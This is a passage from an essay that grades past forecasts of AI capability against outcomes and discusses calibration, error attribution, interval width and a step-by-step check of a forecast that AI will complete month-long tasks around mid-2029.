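| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
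| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (2025 survey) | 81% |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

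Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were within their stated intervals, and the other two were much too slow. If these were independent 80% intervals, three or fewer of the five would contain the outcome 26% of the time, so the count is compatible with good calibration. The size of the misses is more informative. Todd's forecasts for 2026 and 2030 imply that FrontierMath scores would rise by roughly one unit a year on the logistic scale from the benchmark section, but from the end of 2025 to September 2026 they rose at about four units a year.

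Todd and most other forecasters expected the economy to change little by now, and they were right. Forecasts of what AI models can do evidently don't carry over directly to forecasts of employment or GDP.

The results also depend on which forecasts are checked. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By mid-August, five of its twelve forecasts had been settled, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four were too optimistic about AI, including predictions that it would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions attract attention, so famous forecasts will overestimate the speed of progress more often than forecasts from a panel in which everyone answers the same question.

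### Errors in the curve and errors in the inputs

A forecast can be wrong because the curve was wrong or because inputs such as spending and compute grew at an unexpected rate. Once the outcome is known, a forecaster can separate these two sources of error by putting the actual inputs into the original curve.

Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow fourfold a year for two years, and expects each tenfold increase to add 10 points to a benchmark score. They therefore forecast a gain of 12 points from a 16-fold increase in compute. Suppose compute then grows only threefold a year, or ninefold in total, and the score rises by 20 points. The forecast was 8 points too low. For a ninefold increase, the same relationship between compute and score predicts a gain of 9.5 points, which is 10.5 points too low. The overestimate of compute offset 2.5 points of that error.

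Lifland and Kokotajlo's results suggest that errors in predicting inputs can differ a lot in size from errors in linking those inputs to benchmark scores. Compute mostly grew at the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, except possibly for the largest single training run. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. But scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 2.5 points by mid-2025, instead of the predicted 13. Since the inputs were close to the forecast, most of this error probably came from the assumed link between inputs and scores.

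They also made two other kinds of error. AI's contribution to software research was behind pace mainly because they later lowered their estimate for early 2025, so the forecast curve had started too high. The graph of time horizons they originally shared also contained a mistake. Actual progress was 0.66 times the pace of that graph, but 1.04 times the pace of the central trajectory they say their statistical model supported. The same forecast can therefore look about 50% too fast or almost exactly right, depending on which version someone scores.

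For panels, this separation is usually impossible, because most published answers give a score or a date without the compute or spending that the forecasters assumed. In the 2025 survey, forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about a factor of two. This could have contributed to the panels' errors, since revenue helps pay for compute.

But Todd attributes much of the error in the early forecasts to the trend curve they extrapolated. Epoch AI found that growth in its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, and Todd often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. A 40% speedup shortens a seven-month doubling time to five months, so growth over two years is 28-fold instead of 11-fold.

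The record also contains few independent outcomes. The forecasts of mathematics, programming and time horizons mostly concern the same few AI models, and the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning training. Dozens of forecasters underestimated the effect of that training, but their errors are closer to one shared mistake than to dozens of independent ones. The next surprise may have a different cause, and forecasters may overestimate progress instead.

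### How wide, and in which direction

Past results suggest that intervals should be wider than those from a single fitted trend. If only half of past outcomes fell inside a forecaster's 80% intervals, and the errors were normally distributed and centered on the forecast, the intervals should be 1.9 times as wide. But estimating that factor well takes many separate outcomes, and AI has few. Including rival curves is a better-grounded way to widen an interval. In January, for example, the trend since 2024 would have justified an upper end of about 60 hours for Cotra's forecast.

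When a benchmark forecast extends the long-run trend, the evidence favors leaving more room for fast progress. Revisions to past forecasts also support this. Sarma and colleagues report that in one series of expert surveys, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 within about a year. Prediction markets and forecasts based on compute trends have also moved to earlier dates. Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction have probably been adjusting too little to new evidence.

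Shifting the median after each surprise can go wrong too, as Cotra's March guess may show. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. By July, further data had raised the estimate to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates for Anthropic that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Pace and speedup are different measures, but someone who had moved every date later because of the February estimate would soon have had to reverse that change.

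Forecasts can also be too low for benchmarks but far too high for ordinary work. Naam calculates that the time horizons implied by *AI 2027* are 111 times too high when measured against internal work at OpenAI and 114 times too high against internal work at Google. A forecaster should therefore not use errors on benchmarks to adjust forecasts about ordinary work, or the reverse.

### Are wide intervals useless?

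A forecaster who widens the interval after every miss can end up with a range too wide to act on. An interval from 2027 to 2100, for example, would rarely help anyone, even though it would rarely be wrong. Some scoring rules discourage this by penalizing unnecessary width. A standard score for 80% intervals adds the interval's width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better.

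In the ten-observation example, the four-step intervals of 1.2 doublings either way missed by 0.3 and 0.8 doublings, so their average score is 7.9 (2.4 for width plus 5.5 for the misses). Intervals of 2 doublings either way would have just contained both outcomes and improved the score to 4. Intervals of 6 doublings either way would also have contained both, but their score of 12 would have been worse than the original 7.9.

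A wider interval can also improve a decision. Suppose an agency needs a year to prepare for AI systems that complete month-long tasks, and that being unprepared would cost ten times as much as preparing too early. Preparing is worthwhile once the chance that such systems arrive within a year exceeds 10%. At the end of 2026, a normally distributed forecast centered on mid-2029 with an 80% interval two years wide puts that chance at about 3%, so the agency would wait. Doubling the interval's width raises the chance to 17%, so the agency should start preparing.

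Sarma and colleagues compare this with defense planning, where planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. They recommend setting triggers in advance for reconsidering a plan, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. A trigger is useful even when nobody can predict when it will occur, as long as there is time to act afterward. When preparation would take longer than that, the agency has to rely on the forecast and its error bars.

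### Checking one forecast from start to finish

Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI systems will complete month-long tasks around mid-2029. This forecast is a good one to check in full because they published enough detail and some later results are available.

1. **List the predictors and their observed ranges.** The only predictor is release date, which runs from February 2019 (GPT-2) to April 2025 (o3). The outcome is the logarithm of the 50% time horizon, which rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, or 11.7 doublings. Compute, spending and training methods are not in the equation.

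2. **Test the convex hull in stated units.** In calendar years, the hull is the interval from 2019.1 to 2025.3. Mid-2029 is outside it.

3. **Measure the distance.** The target is 4.2 years beyond the last observation, about two thirds of the observed span. The time horizon must also grow 91-fold, or 6.5 doublings, beyond the longest one measured.

4. **Fit rival forms.** Starting from o3, a steady doubling every 207 days reaches 167 hours in December 2028, while Kwa and colleagues' fitted line, which passes below o3, reaches it in mid-2029. Fitting the line only to systems from 2024 and 2025 gives a date around 2027. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 207 days, the date is February 2028. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling 100 times o3's time horizon reaches 167 hours only in December 2030. With a ceiling below 167 hours, it never does.

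5. **Check for new kinds of training.** Reasoning training began in September 2024, so only the last few systems in the data have it. The data contain no system from a period in which AI did much of the research, and probably none with some of the methods that developers will use by 2029. Adding either of these as a predictor would put the target outside the hull in a direction with no observations at all.

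6. **Backtest at the same distance.** A straight line fitted to the logarithms of METR's earliest time horizons (2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 for GPT-3, 36 for GPT-3.5 and about four minutes for GPT-4) gives these forecasts:

| Last system in the fit | Systems | Forecast for April 2025 | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 2 | 56 minutes | 6.2 hours |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 3 | 11 minutes | 49 minutes |
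| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 | 29 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Measured | | 110 minutes | about 40 hours |

Three of these forecasts run 3.7 to 4.9 years ahead, close to the 4.2 years needed. They were too low by 1.0, 5.6 and 3.9 doublings, or 0.6, 3.2 and 2.2 years at 207 days per doubling. Kwa and colleagues' interval extends only about one year in each direction. All six forecasts in the table were too low, but they share just two outcomes. The test is too harsh in one way, because these forecasts rest on two to four systems and Kwa and colleagues had 12. It is too lenient in another, because METR measured the early systems years later, with tasks and a scale that nobody had in 2020.

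7. **Report the interval within one form beside the spread across forms.** If the long-run exponential continues, the forecast is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Across the rival curves, the date ranges from about 2027 to December 2030, or never if the ceiling is low enough. The spread has no stated probability, and it doesn't cover the changes in step 5.

Later data make the early part of that spread more likely, because a trend starting from 40 hours in November 2026 reaches month-long tasks between July 2027 and early 2028.
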